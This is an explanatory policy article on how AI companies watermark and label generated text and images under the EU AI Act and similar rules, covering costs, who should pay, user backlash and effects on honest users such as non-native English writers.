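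Labels can also change what people believe about unlabeled content. In an experiment that predates current chatbots, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) put fact-checkers' warnings on only some false headlines. Participants believed the false headlines without warnings more than a comparison group that saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. It disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, so that a missing label no longer looked like approval.

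Both studies used headlines in surveys, and people may react differently to pictures in a feed. But the implied truth effect should worry anyone relying on partial labelling, which is what platforms provide. If readers came to expect labels on Instagram, the 90 AI-made images it left unlabelled in Indicator's March test could gain credibility from the 15 it labelled. The experiment's remedy suggests that credentials on genuine photographs may be as useful as marks on artificial ones, though those credentials can expose a filmmaker's name.

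### Catching copied models

Text watermarks can help providers detect when rivals copy their models, a benefit the public doesn't share. A developer can train a new model on the output of a stronger one, which is cheaper than producing good training data from scratch, but most large providers forbid it. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal's mark passes into a model trained on marked text, a property they call radioactivity, so the mark's owner can test a rival's model for signs of copying.

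The trace arises much as in watermark distillation, though the copier doesn't intend it. If the key leads the original model to write "positions" after "the new factory will create 300", and thousands of training documents were watermarked with that key, the new model learns a slight preference for "positions" there. The owner then collects text from the suspect model and runs the ordinary detector on it.

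The owner can detect even a faint trace because it can collect as much text as it likes. A detector that needs 50 tokens of fully marked text needs 100 times as many, or 5,000, if copying passes on a tenth of the signal. If copying passes on a hundredth, the detector needs about 500,000 tokens, roughly the length of a thousand press releases. Short passages and light edits, which make detection hard for a teacher, hardly matter here.

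Using more keys makes it harder for a provider to tell whether another model was trained on its answers. If the provider drew a new key for every answer, the training text would average out to its own model's ordinary probabilities and leave no trace. Spreading answers over 64 sets of keys, as Mistral did in some of its tests, probably makes the trace much weaker for the same reason.

Accountability also depends on how much of a model's output is marked. OpenAI's API customers get the watermark only if they switch it on, and a developer who meant to copy the model would have no reason to. Anthropic's watermark is always on, so it is much better suited to exposing copying.

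A trace doesn't prove that somebody copied on purpose. Marked text is spreading across the web, and a developer who trains on web pages will absorb some of it without ever buying an answer from Claude. The strength of the trace would help distinguish deliberate copying from accidental, but a company would have better evidence of deliberate copying if its own logs showed that the rival's accounts had requested millions of answers.

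## How have AI companies responded?

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Anthropic marks text more widely. It marks the text of every current Claude model for all customers worldwide. OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for users in the EU. Outside the EU, it adds the mark only when an API customer (a business that builds on its models) asks for it.

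### Who signed the Code

The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, days before the marking duty took effect. By mid-November there were 266. Only the 103 companies that signed as providers promised to watermark anything. The other 163 promised only to label what they publish.

Meta was the least predictable of the large AI companies that signed as providers. In 2025 it refused to sign a different EU code, for general-purpose AI models, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A year later, De Biase reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026) that Meta had accepted the code on generated content.

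The 2025 code covered copyright and security as well as transparency. The newer one covers a single duty, which Meta would have had to meet anyway, and Meta's researchers had already built watermarks for text, images, sound and video. Signing also brings a legal benefit, because enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

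Signing the Code didn't mean that a company marked its text right away. OpenAI announced its support for the Code in June, but in August its help page still listed marks only for images and audio. The law appears to have allowed this, because ChatGPT was on the market before 2 August and so had until 2 December to comply. According to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, text that a chatbot wrote before 2 August never needs a mark.

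### Four approaches to text

| Company | Method | Regions | Products | Opt-out | Detector access | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide | Claude apps, Claude Code, API, partners' clouds | None | By application: regulators, media, researchers, schools, some businesses | EU AI Act; no durable way to limit marking by region |
| OpenAI | textGrain | EU by default | ChatGPT and Codex; API on request | API customers get no mark unless they switch it on | By application: researchers and expert organisations | EU AI Act; wants to learn from use before going further |
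| Google | SynthID-Text | Not tied to the EU | Gemini, since 2024 | Unclear | Restricted | To identify AI-generated text |
| Mistral | Keyrings | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | To show whether AI wrote a text, and which model |

Google is the only one of the four that marked its chatbot's text before any EU duty applied. It also has more to mark than Anthropic because Gemini produces sound and video as well as text and pictures. United Nations University notes that Anthropic's duty under Article 50 is narrower for that reason.

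Anthropic uses a version of Google's text watermark, and in May 2026 OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID to its images alongside content credentials. For text, OpenAI built its own scheme, textGrain. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID for text, but according to Rijo, it gave no figures for those comparisons.

Two companies that use the same watermarking method can't read each other's watermarks, because each has its own secret key. A fact-checker with access to Google's text detector couldn't use it to identify a passage from Claude.

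### Why Claude's mark is worldwide

Anthropic disclosed its watermark by updating its help pages in the second week of August 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took the quiet announcement as a sign that the company regarded the watermark as compliance work. On 14 August, after several days of complaints, Anthropic published a longer explanation.

Anthropic marks text at the level of the model, so customers who buy Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also get marked text. A firm that builds a chatbot on Claude gets the watermark without doing anything and can't refuse it. Anthropic adds content credentials only where a platform offers Claude's own features for creating files, so a company that uses Claude through Google Cloud would get the watermark but probably no credentials.

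Anthropic says customers in places like Texas get a mark that only European law requires because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". It gives no further detail, but one likely difficulty is that the origin of a request may not show where the text will be published. Suppose the heat pump company hires a public relations agency in London, which drafts press releases in an American software firm's writing tool that runs on Claude. Anthropic receives the request from a server in Virginia, and the finished release appears on a German website.

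The AI Act can apply to foreign providers when people in the EU use their output, and a provider can't tell from a request where the text will end up. Marking everything removes the need to guess, but it also means marking a great deal of text that nobody in Europe will read. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, so worldwide marking may not be permanent.

### OpenAI's regional default

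OpenAI accepts the risk that Anthropic avoids. If the London agency wrote the same release in ChatGPT, the text would carry no mark, even though Germans would read it. Rijo reports that OpenAI said starting with the EU gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". OpenAI has not said what makes a user or a piece of text "eligible" for the mark.

Nobody has tested whether this satisfies the Act. OpenAI could argue that its duty concerns the service it offers inside the EU, and that a British customer who publishes abroad is responsible for the consequences. A regulator could reply that the duty depends on where people use the output, so that a provider can't avoid it by generating text elsewhere.

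OpenAI's choice for the API has a firmer legal basis, because companies that build their own chatbots on its model have the legal duty to mark the output themselves. OpenAI lets these companies turn watermarking on and says they can "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". A hospital that wants no watermark near its drug names can leave watermarking off, but it would not have that choice with Claude.

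But many customers never change a default. A three-person firm could launch a chatbot in the EU without reading OpenAI's announcement and be in breach from the first day, even though its supplier had a working watermark ready. Anthropic's default protects that firm but brings no legal benefit to a business that serves only Americans.

### The watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI had a text watermark long before the EU required one. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had built the tool but not released it, and OpenAI confirmed the work in an update to a blog post. The tool had been ready for nearly a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, which means since about autumn 2023.

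According to internal documents, the method is 99.9% effective. This can't be compared with textGrain's seemingly much weaker results without the text length and false positive rate behind the older figure.

OpenAI had also surveyed people worldwide, who supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to The Verge Today's *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*. Yet almost 30% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed said they would use the product less if it had a watermark. They were reportedly asked to suppose that a rival had none. The results are compatible because most people in the first survey would benefit from a detector as readers, teachers or employers, whereas the people in the second would have had their own text marked.

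OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. Someone could remove the mark by having another model reword the text. The company also feared that a detector would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a language that isn't their own, and TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reports that it was hesitant to harm people with benign uses. Anthropic's customers now face a similar problem, since every translation Claude writes carries the mark.

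Outsiders can't tell which reason weighed most. The technical objections remain, but the law has changed. In October 2026 OpenAI published figures showing how quickly editing weakens its watermark, and it released the watermark anyway. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of going first, and OpenAI turned its watermark on by default only in the region where competitors must have one too. That fits a company worried about losing users to an unmarked rival, though it also fits OpenAI's own account of a cautious trial.

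### The August revolt

Anthropic's announcement offered a rough test of the 30% figure. Anthropic was about to mark text worldwide, while most of its competitors, apart from Google, had no plans to do so outside the EU.

Within days, dozens of people wrote on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four people who had cancelled. *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the interviews. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, had been paying for Claude Max, a plan that starts at $100 a month. He used it mostly for programming, but also for research and revising his work.

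Villarroya worried that the mark would remain when the writing was his own and Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling, corrected citations or lightly summarised a paragraph. He thought this could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI. He said he was moving to Cursor and Grok 4.6 for programming. Others disliked leaving a lasting trace in work for clients, including software projects.

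Some of these fears are more justified than others. A translation does carry the full mark, but Anthropic says proofreading usually leaves too little to detect because Claude chooses only a handful of the words. The fear about software projects looks mostly misplaced, at least for short programs, which carry very little of the mark.

Other objections were unrelated to false accusations. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*, quotes someone outside the EU who asked why work done on a paid subscription should carry a mark. Some users admitted that they didn't want clients or teachers to find out they had used Claude. John Gruber's complaint was about prose. In his Daring Fireball essay, *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), he holds the company to its promise that readers would lose nothing.

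Hardly any of the people who cancelled that week can have been reacting to worse answers, because most had probably never received a watermarked sentence from Claude. On 14 August, Anthropic still described the watermark as something future Claude models would have, and it had not yet added it to older ones. These people objected to the idea of watermarking, or to what somebody might do with the evidence, so improving the sampling method would not have won them back.

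### Did Anthropic lose customers?

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. That can be true even though the posts on X were sincere. If, for illustration, Claude had a million paying subscribers and 5% of them cancelled in an ordinary month, about 11,700 would cancel each week. If 60 people announced on X that they were leaving, and 20 others left silently for each of them, those 1,260 cancellations would be roughly a tenth of an ordinary week's total and hard to notice.

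OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users implied a much larger loss. If 30% of those million subscribers disliked the watermark enough to use Claude less, and only one in ten of them cancelled, 30,000 people would have left. If they had all left in the first week, cancellations would have more than tripled, and Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed.

The August figures suggest that people are much more willing to object to a watermark in a survey than to leave over one, but they are weak evidence. The only statement about the total comes from the company, which had every reason to play down the revolt, and it came within a week of the announcement. Annual subscribers and firms with contracts leave later, if at all. A count of cancellations also misses people who keep the product but use it less.

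Pearl thought the cancellations might be a blip or less. He noted that people regularly announce on X that they are leaving AI companies, and that some of those leaving Claude also blamed an unrelated newspaper article about the chief executive's family. There has been no sign since then of a lasting loss of customers. A company's subscriber figures for later months would be better evidence than posts on X, but they would be hard to interpret, because new models and prices affect subscriber numbers far more than a few hundred angry users leaving.

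Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, and they matter more to it than individual subscribers. They also have more reason to want a mark, since European firms that build on Claude need one to comply. But a firm outside Europe could dislike the mark as much as Villarroya did and not post about it.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta has published more watermarking research than any other company here except Google, but it isn't clear whether its chatbot's text carries the TextSeal watermark. A company meets the duty by running a watermark for every user, not by publishing the method.

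Microsoft has to deal with marks from several sources because it sells other companies' models as well as its own. Text from Claude carries Anthropic's watermark when customers use the model through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for building on AI models. In October, OpenAI was still working with its cloud partners on marking the text its models produce there. So two teams at one company could request the same press release through Foundry, one from Claude and one from an OpenAI model, and only the Claude text would be marked.

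Microsoft also offers marks that people can see or hear. According to its support pages, users of Microsoft 365, its office software, can put the words "AI-Generated" or the Copilot icon in the corner of a generated video, or have a voice say at the beginning or end of a recording that AI made it. Users have to turn this on in their privacy settings. These marks can help a deployer with its duty to disclose, but they can't replace the provider's machine-readable mark.

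### Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers

Amazon's response is much less clear. Like Microsoft, it sells Claude through its cloud with Anthropic's watermark in the text, but that doesn't show whether Amazon watermarks text from its own models. Amazon signed the 2025 code on general-purpose models, which didn't commit it to the code on generated content.

xAI, which makes Grok, matters because some of the people who left Claude went there. If xAI offers Grok in the EU, the marking duty applies to it whether or not it signs the Code. It isn't clear how, or whether, it marks Grok's text. Villarroya could therefore have exchanged a watermark that its maker had announced for one that its maker hadn't, or for none at all.

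Other users considered moving to Chinese models. China's labelling rules don't require text watermarks, so a Chinese company that fully complies with them may not have one. It still has to meet Article 50 if it offers a chatbot to Europeans.

Open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, make watermarks easier to avoid because people can run them without watermarking the output. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so they are an obvious choice, though models from other countries would also work.

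### After the 2 December deadline

Anthropic appears to have finished the main part of its work by 2 December 2026, when the extension for older systems ended. By 3 December, it listed text watermarks on 19 models, including versions released well before August. In August, it had promised only to add watermarks to older models over the following months.

On six of the 19 models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), the mark may still be unreliable when a customer changes the randomness settings. API customers change those settings for ordinary reasons, such as wanting more predictable answers, but anyone who wanted unmarked text could do the same on purpose. That comes close to an opt-out, which Anthropic doesn't officially offer. Anyone using this method would have to give up the newer models, for which Anthropic lists no such problem.

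Mistral published Keyrings on the day the extension ended. The scheme can mark text that Mistral generates on its own servers, but not text from downloaded copies of its open-weight models.

In October, OpenAI promised to mark eligible EU text within weeks, which would have put its rollout just before the deadline. It also planned to release textGrain as open source. If it does, a small company running an open-weight model could use the same watermark as ChatGPT, with its own key, instead of designing one.

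## Who pays now, and who should?

A three-person company that used OpenAI's textGrain code would avoid the design work, but it would still have to install, test and document the mark and run a detector. Although the law assigns that work to the company as a provider, the company may recover the money from its customers, and some costs never appear in its accounts. The table separates the parties the law binds from those who end up paying.

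| Cost | Who is legally bound | Who else pays, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answers | Nobody, since the AI Act sets no limit on lost quality | Users, mainly of small or strongly marked models; readers, when an error gets past the editor |
| Less varied answers | Nobody | Users who ask for several versions |
| Speed and computing | Providers | Customers, through prices; platforms that choose to check uploads |
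| Lost privacy and features | Providers, and deployers that keep logs | Users whose prompts or names leak; hospitals and law firms that move work to their own servers |
| Compliance work | Providers and deployers | Customers, through prices; taxpayers, who fund the regulators |

Platforms have almost no marking duties under Article 50, and readers have none. Readers' main burden is working out what a label means. The table also leaves out the suspicion people face when their text carries a mark, even if they did nothing wrong.

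Higher prices are probably the least important burden on users. Google found that generating marked text took 0.57% longer. If computing made up the whole price of a $20 monthly subscription and the provider passed on the full increase, the customer would pay 11 cents more a month.

### What officials have counted

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which priced the changes that became the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives no estimate of the cost of marking. It estimates that documentation, traceability and user information cost about 8,000 euros for each high-risk system. For all providers of high-risk systems together, it gives 100 to 500 million euros a year, plus about 100 million for verification. A chatbot that drafts press releases isn't high-risk, so these figures don't apply to it. The document states that there is "no reliable evidence or estimate"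 of compliance costs for measures beyond those it priced.

Article 50(2) lets providers cite the cost of implementation when they defend a weaker mark, but regulators have no official figure to compare their claims with.

The document does give a wage of 40 euros an hour for staff in information services, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose the three-person company builds its chatbot on a model that already carries a mark, and spends 40 hours on checking and paperwork. That costs 1,600 euros, or 0.08% of a turnover of 2 million. If a company with a turnover of 2 billion spent fifty times as much, it would pay 80,000 euros, or 0.004%. The small company would pay a share of its turnover twenty times as large for the same duty.

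An organization might spend 160 hours of work, or 6,400 euros, adding its own mark to an open-weight model. The detector could cost more. A simple one needs only the key and runs on an ordinary computer, but one that keeps a large model loaded on a graphics processor rented at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year, even if nobody uses it.

The European Commission's Code of Practice lets small firms use another company's mark and detector and rely on the supplier's test results, though they stay responsible for the outcome. But the requirement that detectors work across companies by February 2027 could increase small firms' workload. If a fact-checker's software sent every passage to every provider, a firm with 500 customers would receive as many queries as Google. One remedy in the Code is a public signpost, a readable mark in the content that identifies which detector to query. Another is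 a detector shared by several companies, and small firms must be free to join.

Trade groups want more relief. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, quotes a mid-sized industrial company that spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" on compliance without improving its product. That complaint is about the AI Act in general, and much of the expense probably comes from the high-risk rules. EAIF (2025), an industry group, addressed marking specifically. It asked that, until interoperable European standards exist, the law treat small firms as compliant if they make their best effort with available standards.

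An exemption would be reasonable for a firm that has to build its own mark, because there is no written standard to follow. It makes less sense for a firm that hasn't switched on a working mark its supplier offers. Article 50 already takes feasibility and cost into account, so a blanket exemption would mostly protect firms that hadn't tried to comply.

### Why companies wait for each other

A company that marks its text pays for something that mostly benefits others. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) notes that when content passes between organisations, the one that pays to embed the mark may not be the one that gains from checking it. Users who dislike the mark can also switch to a competitor that doesn't use one.

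Suppose two chatbot companies each earn 100 from their users. Marking costs 1, and if only one company marks, it loses 10 to the other. The table shows what the first company earns.

| | Rival marks | Rival doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company marks | 99 | 89 |
| Company doesn't mark | 110 | 100 |

Each company earns 11 more by not marking, whatever its rival does, so neither marks. A rule that binds both removes the fear of losing users and cuts the cost of marking from 11 to 1. This fits the behaviour of OpenAI, which held back its text watermark after a discouraging user survey and released it only once European law required one.

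In this example both companies would still rather have no rule, because each earns 99 when both mark and 100 when neither does. The case for making them mark then rests on the benefit to readers. But a mark can also help its owner, for instance by exposing a rival that trained on its output. If that benefit is worth 3 to each company, each earns 102 when both mark. Each could still gain 8 by dropping the mark while the other kept it, so the companies themselves should want a binding rule. This may partly explain why so many signed the Code.

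The argument weakens when users can switch to a model that the rule doesn't cover. If an unmarked open-weight or foreign model took 5 from each company, each would lose 6 by marking instead of 1. If it took 10, each would be as badly off as if it had marked alone. The people who switched would also be more likely than other users to want to hide their use of AI, so the outputs that matter most to mark would go unmarked.

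European law applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, but it can't do much about a model on somebody's own computer. Outside Europe, Anthropic is almost in the position of the company that marks its text alone. A customer in Texas can get unmarked text from ChatGPT, though not from Gemini. Yet Anthropic reported no rise in cancellations in August. If a company can mark its text alone and lose so few customers, companies needed the shared rule less than they thought.

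*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) predicted that once marks became standard, companies could sell unmarked "ghostwriting access" at a premium. So far, business customers who build on OpenAI's models get unmarked text by default. A premium could still appear if more countries adopted the rule and unmarked text became scarce.

A rule can also fail by requiring a mark without specifying how good it must be. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that companies then have an incentive to spend as little as they can on compliance while still gaining the reputational benefit. A stronger mark reduces the variety or quality of a company's output, but the benefit of better detection goes to other people. Companies that all have to mark their output therefore compete by marking it more weakly.

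They propose shared tests, independent auditors and penalties, and cite cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, as a precedent. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, the US standards agency NIST validates the results, and government purchasing depends on that validation. The comparison is imperfect because a module either implements the standard or doesn't, whereas a text watermark's detection rate depends on the text. Each company now chooses its own test conditions, but a regulator could still require all of them to report detection rates on the same passages, with the same edits and the same false positive rate.

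### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. One advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide who is morally to blame. If a carmaker can prevent an injury with a ten-dollar part, and drivers could prevent it only by giving up driving at night, the carmaker should pay.

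For AI output, this favours making providers pay, especially model developers. Suppose 1,000 companies build chatbots on the same model. If each added its own mark for 6,400 euros, they would spend 6.4 million in total. If the developer added one mark and each company spent only the 1,600 euros on checking, the total would be 1.6 million plus the developer's one-time cost. Yet the AI Act binds whoever puts the finished system on the market, and the Code only encourages model developers to build the mark in. OpenAI and Anthropic already do so. Requiring any developer that sells access to a model to give its customers a working mark, a detector and test results would cost those two little and spare small firms most of the work.

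The companies that profit from generating content should also pay for detecting it. Paul Friedl, in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), points out that convincing synthetic media is cheap and fast to produce but still demanding and expensive to mark and detect. If fact-checkers had to pay for detection, these companies would pass part of their costs to people who never asked for the content.

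But Calabresi's test is about avoiding harm, and a mark doesn't necessarily prevent harm. A swindler can reword his text or use a model that doesn't mark its output, and he is then just as dangerous, however cheaply the provider could have marked the text. The argument is much stronger for images, where the mark usually survives editing, than for text. With text, providers can mainly prevent careless misuse, which justifies a small cost but probably not a large one.

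Providers also don't know how their output will be used. A paragraph Claude writes about a factory could go into a press release, a novel or a private email, and the press officer knows which. This is an argument for having deployers pay for disclosure. Their share is usually small. The European label is free, and if the press officer spent ten minutes deciding about each of 100 pictures a year, that would take about 17 hours and cost the heat pump company roughly 670 euros.

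Broadcasters dispute that the burden is small. The European Broadcasting Union and several private media groups wrote to the Commission in June 2026, before it settled the guidelines. EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) reports their complaint that the draft definition of a deepfake was too broad and would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media. They have an interest in fewer labels, but over-labelling would also hurt readers, who learn little from a label that appears on nearly everything.

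Meta had a similar problem in 2024, when it labelled genuine photographs as AI content because somebody had retouched them with an AI tool. It changed the policy after users complained (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026, *From Forensics to Ecosystems*). The software could detect that someone had used an AI tool, but the photographer knew what the tool had done. So it makes sense for the law to leave the visible label to the deployer, as long as the definition is narrow enough to apply in ten minutes.

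### Platforms and taxpayers

If LinkedIn serves a copy of the factory picture without its manifest, it saves itself a little work but wastes what the provider spent on signing the picture and what the heat pump company spent on preserving the signature. By Calabresi's reasoning, platforms should have to keep marks intact and show them, since nobody else can do either once the picture is on their servers.

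Under the EU's Code on marking, providers who also run a platform are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata. Friedl notes that China extends its duties to platforms and users, and that India's new rules centre on intermediaries. According to *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026), California will require large platforms from 2027 not to strip marks, "to the extent technically feasible".

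Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law, also explains why the duty should stay narrow. She fears that automated moderation will start to treat a mark, or a missing one, as evidence that content is deceptive or unlawful. No major platform filters by watermark yet, according to a British parliamentary briefing she cites. A duty to preserve and display marks doesn't require filtering, and lawmakers could say so. Scanning every upload for every company's watermark would be a much heavier duty, and would make more sense for pictures and video than for short text posts.

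The case for public money is that people who never use a chatbot also benefit if they can find out where a picture came from, and nobody can charge them for it. Taxpayers already contribute. The European Commission estimated that central supervision of AI systems would take 55 staff at about 60,000 euros a year each, or 3.3 million euros a year for at least 230 systems. Marking accounts for only part of that, because the estimate covers all of the AI Act's duties for those systems.

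Court disputes may cost more. Edwards expects lawyers to argue over whether a mark proves anything, with "lots of £££ for forensics experts", in lower courts where judges have neither the budget nor the training to handle such arguments. Marking rules create that expense, but no company's compliance budget includes it.

General taxation would be a poor way to pay for the marks themselves, because people who avoid AI would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. It is better suited to things no single company has a reason to pay for, such as the shared library of test passages that Nemecek and colleagues propose. It also suits detectors left behind when companies close. Under the Code, a company that closes with no replacement for its own detector must hand it to the authorities, who will then have to keep it running. A levy on AI companies in proportion to their revenue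 could cover both the library and these detectors without burdening small firms.

Under this division, model developers would pay the largest share, covering the mark, the detector and the tests. Deployers would pay for decisions about visible labels, platforms for keeping marks attached, and the public for common standards, but one cost would remain that no budget covers.

### Honest users

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, argues that the rule will most burden people who use AI properly. He has no sympathy for users who are upset that they can no longer cheat. But he worries that a mark shows only whether someone used AI, not how, and that people hostile to AI will use the mark to accuse those who used it properly.

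The burden falls more heavily on people who speak English as an additional language, who outnumber native speakers roughly four to one by the British Council's estimate. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, describes an analyst who spends a week on research and argument and then asks a model to make her English sound natural. The model may choose every word of the final version, so her report could carry a mark that a native speaker with the same ideas would avoid by writing the report herself.

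Someone who has dyslexia, or who dictates notes because typing hurts, may depend on the model in the same way. Bologa also cites a Carnegie Mellon study of graduate students in which AI cut writing time by 65% and improved quality, with larger gains for those who speak English as a second language. So suspicion would fall most heavily on the people the tool helps most.

Susser and colleagues also worry that detectors might wrongly flag the human writing of English learners more often. That is a serious risk with software that judges style. It should matter much less for watermarks, because the secret key is unrelated to the writer's fluency. The main problem with watermarks is that readers can draw the wrong conclusion about a person even when the detector correctly identifies machine-generated text.

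Suppose 200 of 1,000 students write their own essays and have a model rewrite them in better English, while another 50 have it write the whole essay. All 250 essays carry the mark, and the detector catches 80% of them, which is 160 from the first group and 40 from the second. Every flag correctly identifies text a model wrote, but four out of five flagged students did their own thinking. If half of the 50 cheats also removed the mark, that share would rise to 89%.

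Workers face a similar problem. Susser and colleagues expect companies that buy AI services to welcome marks because they help show how much staff use the tools, and they expect employees to resist the marks as surveillance. Pictures and video have enough room for a mark that reliably identifies an account, but text does not. An employer could therefore trace a slide's illustration to one person more easily than a paragraph.

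The law firm Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* warns lawyers that a brief they wrote and sent to Claude for proofreading or translation may carry the same kind of signature as one that Claude drafted. The warning holds for translation but overstates the risk for proofreading.

Some of the people affected live under governments that never adopted the rule. In *Invisible Ink*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, Litchfield (2026) describes how foreign institutions increasingly shape how AI is governed in Canada while domestic regulation has largely stalled. When a lawyer in Vancouver has Claude translate a letter, the translation carries the European mark, although Canada's parliament has never voted on the rule.

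### Limits on what a mark can prove

Defenders of watermarks reply that few people can detect them. Bergmann (2026) makes this case in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, an article for IBM, which signed the Code. Bergmann rejects the comparison with a scarlet letter because marked text looks like any other text to people without the detector of the company that marked it. This answers part of Masnick's complaint, since people who accuse strangers online can't run Anthropic's tool.

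But the organisations that can apply for access include schools and some employers, who have the most power over the people they check. The restriction is also temporary, because under the Code providers may limit access to text detectors only until more reliable ones emerge. As detectors improve, wrong flags should become rarer, but more people will be able to use the detectors, and readers will misinterpret correct flags more often.

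Edwards blames misinterpretation of the mark on social norms, not Anthropic, because the company has been open about what the mark means. She compares the mark to the record of a car's registered keeper, who may not have been driving when the accident happened. The record is useful in law but shouldn't be used to prove more than it can. She advises anyone whose reputation a mark would destroy to avoid Claude. A novelist can follow that advice more easily than a student who needs help with English, and it will become harder to follow if, as Bergmann expects, most providers add marks worldwide.

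Limiting the mark to text that a model wrote from scratch would protect these users, but Edwards thinks it would make the rule almost useless. Masnick accepts that separating generated text from edited text could also cause confusion. A provider would have to judge whether a long prompt was the user's draft or a set of instructions, and a cheat could paste in AI text and ask for light editing.

Limiting what institutions may do with a result would be more practical. A university could forbid its staff to treat a mark as sole proof of misconduct, and require them to look at drafts and talk to the student first. Providers could make the same rule a condition of access to the detector, and withdraw access from schools that broke it. The Code already requires detectors to offer results in a signed file with a timestamp and a hash of the text, so a student could check that the result concerned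 her essay. She would need a right to see that file, because she can't run the test herself.

Rules that make cheating harder to punish protect honest students, but they also protect cheats, and honest students lose when cheats get better marks. Bologa cites a University of Reading experiment in which 94% of fully AI-written exam answers escaped detection.

Susser and colleagues propose to avoid the conflict by using marks to measure how much AI text is in circulation, without judging individual texts. They compare this to testing wastewater to track a disease. A university that checked 10,000 essays could estimate the marked share as

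marked share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

where d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate. If d is 80%, f is 1% and the detector flags 1,680 essays, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The university could then change how it sets exams without accusing anybody. Susser and colleagues expect students to have little reason to remove marks that can't be used against them.

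The estimate depends on knowing the detection rate, though, and ordinary editing can lower that rate greatly. If students had changed enough words to bring it down to 17%, the detector would flag only about 420 essays. A university that still assumed a rate of 80% would conclude that 4% of the essays were marked. The trend from year to year would be more reliable than any single year's estimate, as long as editing habits stayed the same.

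Students would also have to believe that nobody was looking at their names, since the software scores each essay before it adds up the total. The university could have an outside body run the detector on the essays with names removed and return only the total.

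## Should the same rule cover every domain and medium?

A university can estimate what share of its essays carry an AI mark only if chatbot makers mark text, and lawmakers disagree about whether to require this. The EU, China and South Korea include text in their rules on AI-generated content, but California and India do not.

### Five rules in force

| | Media | Who has duties | Size threshold | Start date |
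|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Text, images, audio, video | Providers (hidden marks); deployers (visible labels) | None | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| China | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Providers, platforms, app stores, users | None | 1 September 2025 |
| California | Images, audio, video | Providers; large platforms and model-hosting sites from 2027; makers of cameras and recorders from 2028 | None for providers; 2 million monthly users for platforms | 2 August 2026 |
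| India | Realistic images, audio, video | Online intermediaries, above all social media platforms | None for the basic duties; 5 million registered users for extra ones | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea | Text, images, audio, video | Companies that develop AI or offer services built on it | None | 22 January 2026 |

The rules differ widely on the press officer's two files. In the EU, the chatbot's maker has to mark both the press release and the picture of the factory. California requires a hidden mark in the picture only. India's rules might cover neither. According to the law firm Freshfields, they apply to audio or visual content that appears real and shows a person or event people could mistake for a real one, and a finished building isn't obviously a person or an event.

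The EU's rule has more exceptions than Article 50's wording suggests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list translation among the minor changes that need no mark. So when Claude translates the press officer's German release, the English version carries a mark the law doesn't require. A transcript of a conversation needs no mark either, but an AI summary of a text does. A car's navigation system needs only metadata, as long as its output can't leave the car. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

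China gives duties to more parties than the others do. In the translation of its rules that AGORA publishes, platforms must check the metadata of what people upload. They label a file as AI-generated if the metadata identify it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform's own software finds traces. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content, and nobody may maliciously remove a label or supply tools for doing so.

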